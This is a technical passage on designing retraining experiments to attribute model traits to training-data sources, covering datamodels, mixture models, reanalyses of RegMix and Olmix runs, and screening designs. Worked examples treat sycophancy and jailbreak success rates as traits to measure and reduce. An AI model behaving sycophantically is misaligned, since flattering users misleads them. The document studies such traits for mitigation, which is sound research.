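The main experiment used four balanced designs, each of which left out two of the eight source types and varied the other six. For each size from one to five sources, a design contained six mixtures, chosen so that each source appeared equally often, plus the mixture of all six sources. The four designs contained 94 distinct mixtures. Siboni and Rostami trained on all 94 in three conditions, for a total of 282 runs: Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B on the motor control papers, and Qwen3-32B on abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. The other 469 runs mostly tested predictions, other model sizes,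 alternative ways of choosing sources, and the order of training.

They then fitted a linear datamodel for each target and subtracted the average coefficient from every coefficient. Each result is the change in accuracy when that source replaces an average source. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points, while replacing one with definitions raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Replacing an average source with multi-hop questions, however, lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

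A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this asymmetry. That is a reason not to choose which data to suspect by resemblance. Siboni and Rostami also trained models on the sources whose text was most similar to the target. For multi-hop questions and critiques on the motor control papers, these models scored 3 to 10 points lower than models trained on the sources the datamodel selected. A developer who suspects that chat data causes sycophancy because it reads as sycophantic could be wrong in the same way.

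An experimenter also has to decide whether to fix the total number of examples or the total number of tokens, because examples can differ greatly in length. In this experiment, the average reference answer had 1.4 words for fill-in-the-blank items and 36.8 for critiques, but answer length had almost no correlation with the estimated effects. With a source such as long documents, though, the two choices would produce very different mixtures.

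### The number of sources is not a separate cause

It is tempting to ask whether training on more types of data helps in general, apart from which types they are. A regression that tries to answer this would be

accuracy = μ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₇z₇ + γd

Here z₁ is 1 if the first source is in the run and 0 if it isn't, and d is the number of sources in the run, so d = z₁ + z₂ + … + z₇. Adding any number c to all seven β coefficients and subtracting c from γ changes each prediction by c(z₁ + … + z₇) − cd, which is always zero. The data therefore cannot determine γ. Siboni and Rostami call this the size alias.

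For instance, suppose three sources have effects of +3, +1 and −1 points and the number of sources has no effect. Effects of +2, 0 and −2 with a bonus of 1 point per source give the same predictions for every subset. Training on every subset would remove the aliases in a fractional factorial, but it would not remove this one because the two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent.

The data do determine the difference between any two sources' effects, which is 2 points for the first and second sources in both versions. Siboni and Rostami therefore report each effect relative to the average source.

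If the regression contains only d, its slope is a weighted average of the source effects. The weights are equal when each source appears equally often at every size. Across 12 combinations of condition and target, the measured slopes correlated at 0.90 with the average source effect. On Qwen3-32B, each additional source raised accuracy on causal explanations by 2.9 points and lowered accuracy on definitions by 0.8 points. A finding that "more tasks help" therefore means only that the average added task helps, though some may do harm.

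The same problem affects the interpretation of *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026), which compared 51 mixtures of five tasks: programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and mixtures of three worked best with larger ones. Programming and mathematics helped each other, whereas programming and creative writing interfered. Siboni and Rostami point out that the trend with dataset size could equally mean that the average effect of a source changes with the budget. Either way, results from one budget may be wrong for a budget a hundred times larger.

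### How well the effects predicted new mixtures

Siboni and Rostami tested each regression on mixtures left out of the fit. The table gives the share of variance in accuracy that each regression explained, after removing differences between targets.

| Regression on | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 0.114 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| Which sources are present | 0.768 | 0.746 | 0.557 |
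| Which sources are present, and all 21 pairs | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.522 |

The pairs made the predictions slightly worse for the cancer abstracts, where the test had only a tenth as many items. Even where the pairs improved the predictions, they did not consistently improve the choice of mixture. With the pairs, the chosen mixture's gain rose from 5.0 to 5.4 points on Qwen3-32B but fell from 5.8 to 4.9 on Mistral-24B.

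Siboni and Rostami also ran a stronger test, in which they recorded their predictions before training the test models. For each target, they dropped every source with a negative coefficient and predicted the gain over training on all seven sources in equal parts, a mixture that no run in the main experiment had used. They then trained models on both mixtures, with three seeds each. In the eight cases where they dropped at least one source, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for predicting no change.

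Accuracy rose in six of the eight cases, by up to 13.8 points. In the other two, the datamodel predicted small gains, but accuracy fell by about a point, which is within the noise. The largest gains came mostly from dropping one harmful source. On Qwen3-32B, the mixture that left out critiques and two other sources raised accuracy on multi-hop questions from 22% to 34%.

Far fewer runs would have been enough to make these choices. Siboni and Rostami refitted the datamodel to 24 randomly drawn runs, used it to choose a mixture from a design they had left out of the fit, and compared that mixture with the design's widest one. On Qwen3-32B, the average gain was 4.8 points, compared with 5.0 when they used all the available runs. The 24 runs took about 22 GPU-hours. With eight runs, the gain varied about five times as much between draws as it did with 24.

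This is encouraging, but choosing a good mixture is easier than estimating seven effects accurately, especially when one source causes most of the harm. On the cancer abstracts, even the full set of runs produced no gain.

### Dose and order

When the budget is split equally, removing some sources also increases the number of examples from each remaining source. Going from six sources to three, for example, doubles each remaining source from 1,000 examples to 2,000. Part of the gain from dropping critiques could therefore come from the extra definitions. Adding each source's share of the examples to the regression did not improve its predictions, but this is only weak evidence that the amount from each source doesn't matter, because in this design a source's share depends entirely on how many others are present.

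A dose-matched control would settle the question. The developer would replace the critiques with an equal amount of neutral data and keep 1,000 examples of each remaining source.

The second limit is that describing training data as a set of sources leaves out the order of training. In 99 further runs, Siboni and Rostami trained models on two sources, either in consecutive blocks or shuffled together. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on critiques first and definitions last scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions than one trained on the same examples in the opposite order. Siboni and Rostami had predicted that the more helpful source would work better last, but this held for only one of five pairs of sources. For another pair, the effect was 5.5 points in the opposite direction.

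Two runs on identical data can therefore differ by as much as the largest source effect in the experiment. Shuffling all the sources together in every run should remove most of this problem. The problem is harder to avoid when the sources belong to different training stages.

### Varying the proportions

Developers usually choose a percentage for each source, not just whether to include it. Statisticians call an experiment on proportions that must add up to 100% a mixture experiment, and the classic examples are recipes and chemical blends. Let x_A be A's share of the budget, from 0 to 1, and likewise for B and C. The first-order model, which the statistician Henry Scheffé introduced in 1958, is

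rate = β_A·x_A + β_B·x_B + β_C·x_C

There is no constant term because the shares add up to 1. Any constant k equals k·x_A + k·x_B + k·x_C, so the three coefficients can absorb it. Each coefficient is the predicted rate for a run on that source alone, and only the differences between coefficients measure the effects of changing the mix. For example, moving a tenth of the budget from C to A changes the predicted rate by 0.1 × (β_A − β_C).

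The second-order model adds a term for each pair:

rate = β_A·x_A + β_B·x_B + β_C·x_C + β_AB·x_A·x_B + β_AC·x_A·x_C + β_BC·x_B·x_C

Six of the seven runs in the three-source example are enough to fit the model. The runs on a single source give β_A = 40, β_B = 20 and β_C = 10. For the run that is half A and half B, 20 + 10 + β_AB/4 = 36, so β_AB = 24. The same calculation gives zero for the other two pairs. The seventh run, with equal thirds, checks the fit. The model predicts (40 + 20 + 10)/3 + 24/9 = 26%, which matches the result. A mismatch would have meant that the three sources interact or that the response is more sharply curved than the model allows.

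The pair coefficients look larger than the effects they describe. A coefficient of 24 means that the half-and-half run is 24/4 = 6 points above the average of the two single-source runs. With run noise of 3 points and one run of each kind, that 6-point difference has a standard error of 3.7 points. Four runs of each kind would reduce it to 1.8.

A curved response to one source can also look like interactions between sources. Suppose the rate depended only on A's share, through the square x_A². Because x_A = 1 − x_B − x_C, this square equals x_A − x_A·x_B − x_A·x_C. The fitted model would show A interacting equally with B and C, although neither B nor C matters. In the example, β_AB is 24 and β_AC is 0, and no curve in A alone could produce that difference. With only two sources, an experimenter could not distinguish a curved response from an interaction.

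### Seventeen domains and 512 runs

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known public data of this kind for *RegMix*. They trained 512 very small language models on a billion tokens each, using different mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, a large public text collection that includes web pages, scientific papers, code and court opinions. They drew the mixtures at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to 100%, and centred it on each domain's share of the available text.

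They measured validation loss on the Pile's web text, which is how badly a model predicts web pages it hasn't seen. They fitted regressions to the 512 results and used them to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. That model performed better than 64 models of the same size trained on other mixtures.

In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) reanalysed the 512 runs with Scheffé models. With 17 domains, the first-order model has 17 single terms, and the second-order model adds 136 pairs. Together, the pairs removed 71% of the squared error that the first-order model left, whereas 136 useless terms would have removed about 27%. An F-test, which compares the improvement per added term with the error that remains, gave F = 6.51. If the pairs explained nothing, F would be near 1.

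Mao and Du then fitted the second-order model with a LASSO penalty, which kept 63 of the pairs. The four strongest all combined web text with another domain:

| Paired with web text | Coefficient | Change in loss at half and half |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | −2.62 | −0.66 |
| Biomedical articles | −2.36 | −0.59 |
| Court opinions | −2.31 | −0.58 |
| Code from GitHub | −2.24 | −0.56 |

The last column is relative to the average of the predictions for each of the two domains alone. Mao and Du conclude that web text is valuable mainly because it complements other domains.

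But the outcome was the loss on web text, which suggests a simpler explanation. A model probably learns a lot about predicting web pages from the first portion of web text in a mixture, and less from later portions. This curved response to one source would produce negative coefficients for the pairings of web text with every other source. The four coefficients are similar in size, which fits this explanation. The data may also contain real interactions, but the web-text pairings are not good evidence for them.

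The single-domain coefficients need similar caution. A collection of emails from the company Enron had the lowest coefficient, so it appeared to be the best domain for predicting web pages. But a coefficient is a prediction for a model trained on that domain alone, and the Enron emails are one of the smallest domains in the Pile. Because the sampling gave more weight to domains with more text, few if any runs came close to using only emails, and the coefficient is mostly extrapolation.

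Mao and Du also checked how well each regression ranked new mixtures, including some used to train larger models. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss. LightGBM is a flexible method that combines many decision trees.

| Regression | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Second-order Scheffé, with LASSO | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
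| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

The billion-parameter figures are based on only 64 mixtures, so the second-order model's apparent lead over LightGBM could be due to chance. The first-order model ranks mixtures well even though the F-test shows that it leaves out a lot. A good ranking is enough for choosing a mixture, but it is weak evidence that a model has attributed the outcome to the right sources.

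### Choosing the mixtures

Statisticians commonly use one of two criteria to decide which mixtures to run. D-optimality minimizes the joint uncertainty of the coefficients. I-optimality minimizes the variance of the model's predictions, averaged over all possible mixtures. In practice, a computer searches for the set of mixtures that scores best on the chosen criterion.

The three-source example shows how the criteria differ. With one run of each of the six mixtures, the average variance of a prediction is 0.63 times the variance of a single run. If the developer can do three more runs, repeating the three half-and-half runs lowers this to 0.37, while repeating the three single-source runs lowers it only to 0.58. Repeating the half-and-half runs is therefore better under I-optimality, but the two options are equally good under D-optimality. D-optimality is the better fit for a developer who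 wants to know which sources cause a trait, and I-optimality for one who wants to find a better mixture.

Mao and Du chose I-optimality. They averaged the criterion over the first-order and second-order models because a developer won't know in advance whether pairs of domains interact. In the best design they found for 17 domains and 512 runs, most domains in a run have a share of zero, and the remaining shares are mostly near 0.5 or 1. A run on one domain measures a single coefficient directly, and an equal split between two domains is the most informative about their interaction. The original random mixtures instead gave small shares to many domains.

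When Mao and Du generated 1,000 random designs of the same size, the average variance of their predictions was about 13 times that of the optimal design. But the saving in runs was only about a quarter or somewhat more. In a simulation, about 350 well-chosen runs ranked the 64 mixtures tested at a billion parameters as well as the original 512 runs did. One likely reason for the gap is that the average variance covers extreme mixtures, such as nothing but emails, where random designs have few runs. The 64 mixtures were not extreme, so precision at the extremes did little to help rank them.

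Mao and Du found even that saving only in simulation, without training any new models. They generated the simulated results from the second-order model they had fitted to the original data, plus random noise, so the model behind the design was guaranteed to be correct. Real training on half emails and half code might behave quite differently, and Mao and Du acknowledge that the saving depends on how well the fitted model describes real training.

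For traits, the biggest danger may be a threshold. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell sharply once the fine-tuning data contained some safety examples, but increasing their share beyond 5% made little further difference. Suppose the success rate is 60% with no safety examples, 15% when they make up 5% of the data, and 10% when they make up half or more. Runs with shares of 0%, 50% and 100% would give rates of 60%, 10% and 10%. The second-order model fitted to these runs would predict a rate of 53% at a 5% share, which is 38 percentage points too high. The design needs some runs with small shares whenever a small share might be enough to change the trait.

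### How many runs, and how much repetition

Chen, Murray and colleagues (*Olmix*, 2026) studied how to set up such experiments while developing the Olmo 3 models. Like Liu and colleagues, they trained small models on many mixtures and used a regression to choose the mixture for a larger one. They repeated this with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, varying the number of runs, and found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m domains. For seven sources this is 24 runs, the number Siboni and Rostami found sufficient.

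The recommendation applies to a regression that predicts the loss as a constant plus an exponential of the weighted sum of domain shares, with one coefficient per domain. The exponential allows some curvature without a term for every pair of domains. The second-order Scheffé model has 28 coefficients for seven domains, so 24 runs are too few to fit it without a penalty.

The best regression depended on the number of runs. One based on power laws predicted best with 25 runs, and the exponential form predicted best with 75 or more. LightGBM, which Liu and colleagues had used with 512 runs, needed more than 118 to fit well. Chen and colleagues suggest that these differences may be why earlier papers recommended different methods.

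They also tested whether each run should contain every domain. Leaving some out worked better when the domains were topics within a web crawl, some of them nearly worthless, but including all of them worked better when the domains were curated datasets. In an attribution experiment, each suspected domain should probably be absent from some of the runs, because otherwise the effect of removing it has to be extrapolated from runs that include it.

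Small sources are difficult to test when the total amount of data is fixed. Giving Olmo 3's 69 hard-coded prompts half of a 100,000-example run would mean repeating each one about 725 times, and part of the measured effect would come from the repetition. When Chen and colleagues limited repetition in the experimental runs, they ended up with a worse final mixture, probably because the runs covered a narrower range. They got better results by applying the limit only when choosing the final mixture.

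That advice is for minimizing loss. In a study of a trait, it's safer to test the effect of repetition directly. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines how the last 500 million tokens of pretraining affect how much refusal a model later loses during DPO. There were only 219 million tokens of safety text, so the team had to repeat it to fill the budget. As a control, they trained another model on a single pass and repeated the later stages with three seeds. The single pass reproduced most of the effect, so the content of the text mattered more than its repetition. However, the control also trained on fewer than half as many tokens, so it removed the difference in repetition but introduced one in token count.

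The list of sources often changes during a project. Ai2's summary, *Olmix* (2026), describes a way to reuse earlier results. The developer keeps the relative proportions of the unchanged sources, treats them as one combined source, and runs a new experiment on only that source and the changed ones. Over five updates, ending with 64 domains, this took 216 runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement. It worked less well when a new source affected the same skills as an old one. A developer who adds a new chat dataset should therefore also vary the existing chat data again.

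### Validation loss and traits

Most experiments on proportions measure loss, because it is precise and varies much less between seeds than a trait rate does. Loss can be a good guide to general ability. Liu and colleagues found that loss on web text tracked most benchmark scores closely, with a correlation near 1 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But they warn that it "may not generalize to every task of interest."

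The link between loss and scores is weaker for tasks where the model has to write its own answer. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared loss on the reference answers with scores across dozens of released models. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if lower loss always meant a higher score, ranged from −0.39 for a programming test to −0.72 for a test of following instructions. Loss on ordinary web pages would probably predict scores even less well, because it isn't measured on the correct answers to the test questions.

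Two traits can also respond differently to the same data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the safety examples that made jailbreaks less successful had little effect on two tests of the model's values. A single loss figure could not have tracked both. Validation loss is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the trait, and the RegMix results provide little evidence about which domains make a model sycophantic. They are more useful as evidence about how to design the experiment.

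A better substitute would be a loss tied to the trait. For example, the developer could write a sycophantic answer and an honest answer to each test prompt and measure how much more probability the model assigns to the sycophantic one. This should be less noisy than a yes-or-no verdict. But a model may assign more probability to a prepared answer without ever writing anything like it, so the developer should first check the measure against how often the models' own answers show the trait, using a few runs on very different sources.

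### Estimates from models that already exist

Many models with documented training data are public, so comparing them might be an alternative to running an experiment. Hamidieh and colleagues compared 52 models, from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They divided the training data into eight domains, such as code, books and web text, and estimated how each domain and each pair of domains relates to performance, after accounting for model size and the amount of data. Code showed strong positive interactions with science and with mathematics, while mathematics and books showed a negative one.

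They describe these estimates as associations, not causal effects. Developers who include a lot of code may also differ in how they filter data or train their models. A retraining experiment can remove those differences, but a comparison of finished models cannot.

The released models also cover very few kinds of mixture. Two directions account for 95% of the variation among the mixtures, even though there are eight domains. One direction is mostly the share of code, and the other is the combined share of books, science and legal text. Those three shares tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are partly aliased. The estimates for individual domains, and even more for the 28 pairs, therefore depend heavily on the fit's assumptions. The most informative models are 30 whose developers deliberately removed certain data, such as code. Together they amount to a small retraining experiment.

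Hamidieh and colleagues tested their estimates by training new models with 30 million and 150 million parameters. For all three tasks and both model sizes, the mixture predicted to be best had a lower loss than the one predicted to be worst. But an even split of the domains beat the predicted best mixture in one of the six cases, and the predicted worst mixture clearly beat the even split in another. The predictions used only the effects of single domains, so the experiment didn't test whether the interactions are real.

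Estimates like these could still help a developer plan an experiment. If estimates from released models suggest that code and science interact, the developer can include enough mixtures of the two to measure that interaction. Even planning this way for traits such as sycophancy or refusal would require someone to measure the trait in all the released models with the same prompts and the same judge.

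## Screening dozens of sources with few runs

A developer may have far more than seven sources. *Olmix* ended with 64 domains, and splitting a web crawl by topic or website can easily give 30 to 200. If only a handful affect the trait, it makes sense to screen first, which means running a small experiment only to produce a shortlist. A source is active if its effect is large enough to matter.

Screening does not provide exact effect sizes or identify most interactions. With 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs, far too many to estimate. The estimated effects of shortlisted sources also tend to be too large, because some sources made the list partly by chance, so the developer has to measure them again with new runs. Woods and Lewis (2015) point out in *Design of Experiments for Screening* that missing an active source is usually worse than a false alarm, because nobody investigates the missed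 source further. A false alarm only adds some follow-up runs, so the threshold for the shortlist should be lenient.

The evidence for the designs below comes from industrial experiments and simulations, so we are inferring that it applies to training data. Lin and colleagues searched for poisoned ImageNet sources with fewer runs than sources, but they used random subsets and image classifiers.

### Twelve runs for eleven sources

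A regular fraction needs 16 runs for 11 sources. In 1946 the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs whose run counts are multiples of four, and one of these handles 11 sources in 12 runs. It starts with the first row below, and each of the next ten rows is the previous row with its last sign moved to the front. The twelfth run leaves out every source. The table extends the seven-source example with four more sources, H to K, which have no effect on sycophancy.

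| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | 34% |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 14% |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 22% |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | 14% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | 10% |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | 10% |
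| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | 22% |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 34% |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | 34% |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 14% |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 22% |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 10% |

For any two sources, each of the four combinations occurs in three runs, so no main effect distorts the estimate of another. The standard error of each estimated main effect is 2 × 3/√12, or 1.7 points.

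An interaction between two sources biases the estimated main effects of the others by a fraction of its size. A and B are both present or both absent in runs 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12. F is present in four of those runs and in two of the other six, so its column has a correlation of 1/3 with the product ab. The estimate for F therefore includes a third of the 4-point interaction, and F appears to raise sycophancy by 1.3 points. Sources I and J also appear to raise it by 1.3 points, while C, D, E, G, H and K appear to lower it by the same amount. The estimates for A and B are correct.

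The same holds for every pair, so each main-effect estimate includes plus or minus a third of each of the 45 two-source interactions that don't involve that source. In the 16-run regular fraction, each estimate includes the whole of at most four interactions, and each interaction distorts at most one estimate. Partial aliasing suits screening when strong interactions are rare, because a 1.3-point error is smaller than the standard error and won't put an inert source on the shortlist by itself. Many interactions together are a bigger problem. If all 45 had a size of 1 point and random signs, they would typically shift an estimate by 2.2 points.

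Partial aliasing also leaves some chance of identifying the interaction. Without noise, a regression on A, B and their product fits all 12 results exactly, whereas a regression on main effects does so only if it includes all 11 sources. Woods and Lewis cite cases in which experimenters found important interactions this way. Noise makes this harder because some of the 55 possible interactions will fit well by chance.

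The run with no sources is impossible under a fixed budget. Reversing every sign solves this, because the last run then contains all 11 sources and each of the others contains five.

Plackett–Burman designs need 32 runs for 30 sources and 104 runs for 100, or twice as many with a foldover.

These designs are orthogonal arrays, meaning that every pair of columns is balanced, but other properties matter too. In *A Graphical Comparison of Screening Designs using Support Recovery Probabilities*, Young, Weese and colleagues (2023) simulated five designs for seven factors in 20 runs. The two best at identifying the active effects were an orthogonal array and a computer-generated design built for a different criterion. An orthogonal array that an earlier study had recommended did worse than both.

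### More sources than runs

A supersaturated design has too few runs to estimate every main effect, even if there are no interactions. Some of its columns must be correlated, because n runs allow at most n − 1 balanced columns that are uncorrelated with one another. The 12-run design already reaches this limit with its 11 columns.

One way to build a supersaturated design is to keep only half of a Plackett–Burman design. Taking the six runs without K (1, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 12) leaves a design for the other ten sources. Each source is present in three runs, and every pair of columns has a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3. Simple comparisons of averages are now badly misleading, even without noise:

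| Source | Rate with it | Rate without it | Apparent effect | True main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.0% | 11.3% | +18.7 | 16 |
| B | 27.3% | 14.0% | +13.3 | 8 |
| H | 15.3% | 26.0% | −10.7 | 0 |
| J | 26.0% | 15.3% | +10.7 | 0 |

J looks harmful because it tends to be present when A and B are. Sparse regression deals with this by looking for a small set of sources that together explain the results. Among the 45 possible pairs, A and B explain the most variance, 97%, and the next best pairs explain 88%. Once A and B are in the regression, adding J explains little more. But run noise of 3 points could easily reverse that ranking, so six runs are too few here.

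Designers try to keep the correlations small. The classic criterion, from Booth and Cox in 1962, is to minimize the squared inner product of two columns, averaged over all pairs. Its main advantage over random subsets is avoiding the most correlated pairs. Marley and Woods, in *A comparison of design and model selection methods for supersaturated experiments*, used such a design for 26 factors in 12 runs, and no two columns had a correlation above 0.33. If coin flips had chosen the subsets, about two pairs of sources would match, or differ, in at least 11 of the 12 runs. Their correlations would be 0.83 or more in size, making the two sources in each pair almost impossible to tell apart.

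Careful design helps less for the typical pair of sources. In *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026) use a lower bound on the largest correlation, √((k − n)/(n(k − 1))) for k sources in n runs. With 100 sources and 30 runs, the bound is 0.15, compared with a typical correlation of 0.18 in a random design. Stallrich, Young and colleagues (2023) remark in *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery* that random designs generally do poorly when there are few runs, but they don't measure the difference for these designs.

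Once a design avoids highly correlated pairs, the exact criterion used to choose it makes little difference. Marley and Woods compared two criteria and found similar results. *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) reports the same conclusion using the same designs.

Stallrich and colleagues show that uncorrelated columns are ideal when the signs of the effects are unknown, but that small positive correlations are better when every active effect is positive. LASSO shrinks each estimated effect towards zero, and it shrinks the active effects less when their columns are positively correlated. With four active sources and a correlation of 0.14 between each pair, the shrinkage is about 30% weaker, so LASSO is less likely to drop one of them. A developer can get this benefit by coding each source so that the higher value stands for the setting that should raise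 the trait.

### How many active sources the runs can recover

Marley and Woods simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of design and scenario. Their best method was the Gauss–Dantzig selector, a relative of LASSO that picks a small set of factors, refits them by ordinary least squares, and drops those with small effects. The table gives the percentage of active sources the selector found. The effect sizes assume run noise of 3 points.

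| Active sources | 22 sources, 18 runs | 24 sources, 14 runs | 26 sources, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, with effects of about 30 points | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 4 or 5, about 24 points | 100% | 85% | 65% |
| 6, about 18 points | 93% | 61% | 43% |

The effects in the table are very large, all of them bigger than Source A's 16 points. In another scenario, five of the nine active sources had effects of about 12 points, and the method found only 55%, 31% and 23% of those five. Supersaturated designs therefore look promising only for traits that a few sources change a lot.

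Marley and Woods recommend fewer than two factors per run and at least three runs for every active factor. In *Supersaturated Screening Designs*, the statistics software maker JMP suggests at least four runs for every active factor. It also warns that the design can't identify all the active factors if there are more than half as many of them as runs. For 100 sources of which five are active, JMP's rule would allow 20 runs, but the limit of two factors per run requires more than 50. The higher number is safer, since Marley and Woods got poor results with 48 factors in 12 runs.

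Finding most of the active sources is also much easier than finding exactly the right set. Young and colleagues simulated 14-run experiments on 24 factors, seven of them active, each with an effect of at least 18 points on the scale used here. Even with the best design and penalty, the analysis identified exactly those seven only about 17.5% of the time.

With more runs, the main problem becomes false alarms. Han and colleagues simulated up to 200 factors, five of them active, with some interactions and curvature. With 200 factors and roughly 100 runs, LASSO missed only 1% of the active factors when the largest effect was about 24 points, but it shortlisted about 25 factors, about 20 of them inert. When the largest effect was about 12 points, it missed 21% of the active factors. Cutting 200 sources to 25 is still useful. Screening in successive stages can shorten the list further, though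 in these simulations staged screening also missed more active factors.

The LASSO penalty affects which sources make the shortlist. Software often chooses the penalty for good predictions, which tends to let in too many sources. Young and colleagues found that trying 100 penalty values instead of 12 could change which design looked better. They recommend checking how the selected sources change across the whole range of penalties. A source that stays selected over a wide range is a more credible candidate than one that appears at a single setting.

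The sources under most suspicion should get the columns least correlated with the others. In one of Marley and Woods's designs, the more strongly a factor's column correlated with the others, the more often the analysis missed that factor (the correlation between these two measures was 0.98).

### Bundling sources

Group screening reduces the number of factors to test by bundling sources and including or leaving out each bundle as a unit. The idea comes from blood testing, where laboratories pooled samples and retested individuals only if the pool was positive. For example, a developer could divide 100 sources into 20 bundles of five and test them with a 24-run Plackett–Burman design. If five sources affect the trait and fall into bundles at random, four or five bundles will show an effect. The developer then separately tests the 20 to 25 sources in those bundles.

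A bundle's main effect is the sum of its sources' main effects. If A and B form a bundle and have main effects of 16 and 8 points, the rate is 24 points higher with the bundle (34%) than without it (10%). An interaction between sources in the same bundle only shifts the overall average. For example, A and B always match, so the product ab is +1 in every run. An interaction between two bundles is the sum of the interactions between every source in one and every source in the other.

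Because effects add up, sources with opposite effects can cancel when they are bundled together. Suppose a bundle contains safety refusals, which raise the refusal rate by 12 points, and helpful answers to borderline requests, which lower it by 10. The bundle's net effect is 2 points. With 24 runs the standard error is 1.2 points, so the bundle would probably appear to have no effect, and the developer would discard two of the most important sources.

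Bundling by topic makes this cancellation more likely, because both of these sources are about safety and would naturally be bundled together. Random bundles are safer, since two given sources out of 100 have only a 4% chance of ending up in the same bundle of five. If three active sources raise the trait and two lower it, the chance that some bundle contains an opposing pair is roughly one in four, and the two effects cancel only if they are similar in size. Woods and Lewis note that the risk can be modest when few factors are active, and advise checking it by simulation.

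Bundling by expected sign is better still. The developer can put the sources that should raise the trait into some bundles and those that should lower it into others. A bundle can also mix the two kinds if its "high" setting is the one expected to give more of the trait. *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions* (Draguljić, Dean and colleagues) describes setting factor levels this way, based on experts' knowledge of each factor. In the refusal example, the high setting would include the safety refusals and leave out the borderline answers, and the low setting would do the reverse. The two effects then add up to 22 points.

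This works only if the developer correctly guesses the sign of each source's effect, and the guesses apply to only one trait. Safety refusals and borderline answers push refusal in opposite directions, but they might push sycophancy in the same direction. The effects in a bundle arranged for refusal could then cancel for sycophancy. An experiment that measures many traits should therefore use small bundles or none.

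### Adding a half share

Two-level designs can't show whether half of a source would have nearly the same effect as all of it. A definitive screening design adds a middle level, so each source is absent, halved, or included in full. For k sources it generally takes 2k + 1 runs: k mirrored pairs and one run with every source halved.

With six sources, both runs in the first pair train on half of A. One adds all of B, and the other adds all of C, D, E and F. In the second pair, both runs train on half of B. One adds all of A, D and E, and the other adds all of C and F. Each remaining pair halves a different source and splits the other five between its two runs. As in a foldover, two-source interactions don't distort the main effects, and neither does curvature.

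In the earlier jailbreak example, the half-share runs would suggest that the second half of the safety data is unnecessary, but they couldn't show that a twentieth would have been almost enough.

The estimates of curvature are rough because each source is at half in only three runs, however many sources there are. Curvature is also partially aliased with two-source interactions. The design needs 61 runs for 30 sources, nearly twice as many as a Plackett–Burman design.

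Woods and Lewis compared several screening methods on two mathematical functions with 20 inputs, using one dataset for each design. The functions were strongly curved and had strong interactions between inputs.

| Method | Runs | Active inputs found, first function (6 active) | Active inputs found, second function (10 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersaturated design | 16 | 50% | 60% |
| Definitive screening design | 41 | 17% | 10% |
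| Leave-one-out and add-one-in together | 42 | 83–100% | 60–100% |

The supersaturated design's 60% overstates its performance, because the analysis also flagged 90% of the inert inputs. The definitive screening design flagged no inert inputs but missed nearly all the active ones. Its analysis assumed a linear model that fitted these functions poorly.

One-at-a-time testing probably wouldn't work as well for retraining, because the functions it succeeded on had no noise. Averaging the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects gives the correct main effect in the sycophancy example, (20 + 12)/2 = 16 points for A, but each estimate uses only four runs. With run noise of 3 points, the standard error of each estimate is 3 points, however many sources there are. A 44-run Plackett–Burman design would reduce it to 0.9 points.

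### Traits that screening can miss

Screening fails when many sources each contribute a little. Suppose 40 of 100 sources each raise the trait rate by 1 point. When the developer draws subsets at random, the number of these 40 sources included varies between runs. This adds variation with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, which raises the effective noise from 3 points to 4.4. Sparse regression would probably pick a few of the 40 by chance, and another experiment would pick different ones. A shortlist that changes completely between two halves of the runs suggests this problem. The developer then needs either larger, meaningful groups of sources or enough runs to estimate every main effect.

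Screening on main effects also assumes that sources with important interactions have visible main effects. Suppose adding C raises the rate by 10 points when D is present and lowers it by 10 when D is absent. C's main effect is zero, and if D's is too, both would drop off the shortlist even though their combination matters. Redundant sources can also drop off, because most runs contain another source that produces the trait.

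In engineering, factors without active main effects can still have active interactions. Draguljić and colleagues say that practical experiments provide evidence of this "quite frequently", citing work that includes an experiment on cold starts at Jaguar Cars. They therefore prefer to test two-factor interactions from the beginning. They put 20 factors into five bundles of four and use a 16-run resolution V design, which also estimates the interactions between bundles. This design would miss the 10-point interaction between C and D if both were in the same bundle. If they were in different bundles, the interaction would show up unless other interactions between those two bundles cancelled it.

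## Adaptive designs that choose each run from earlier results

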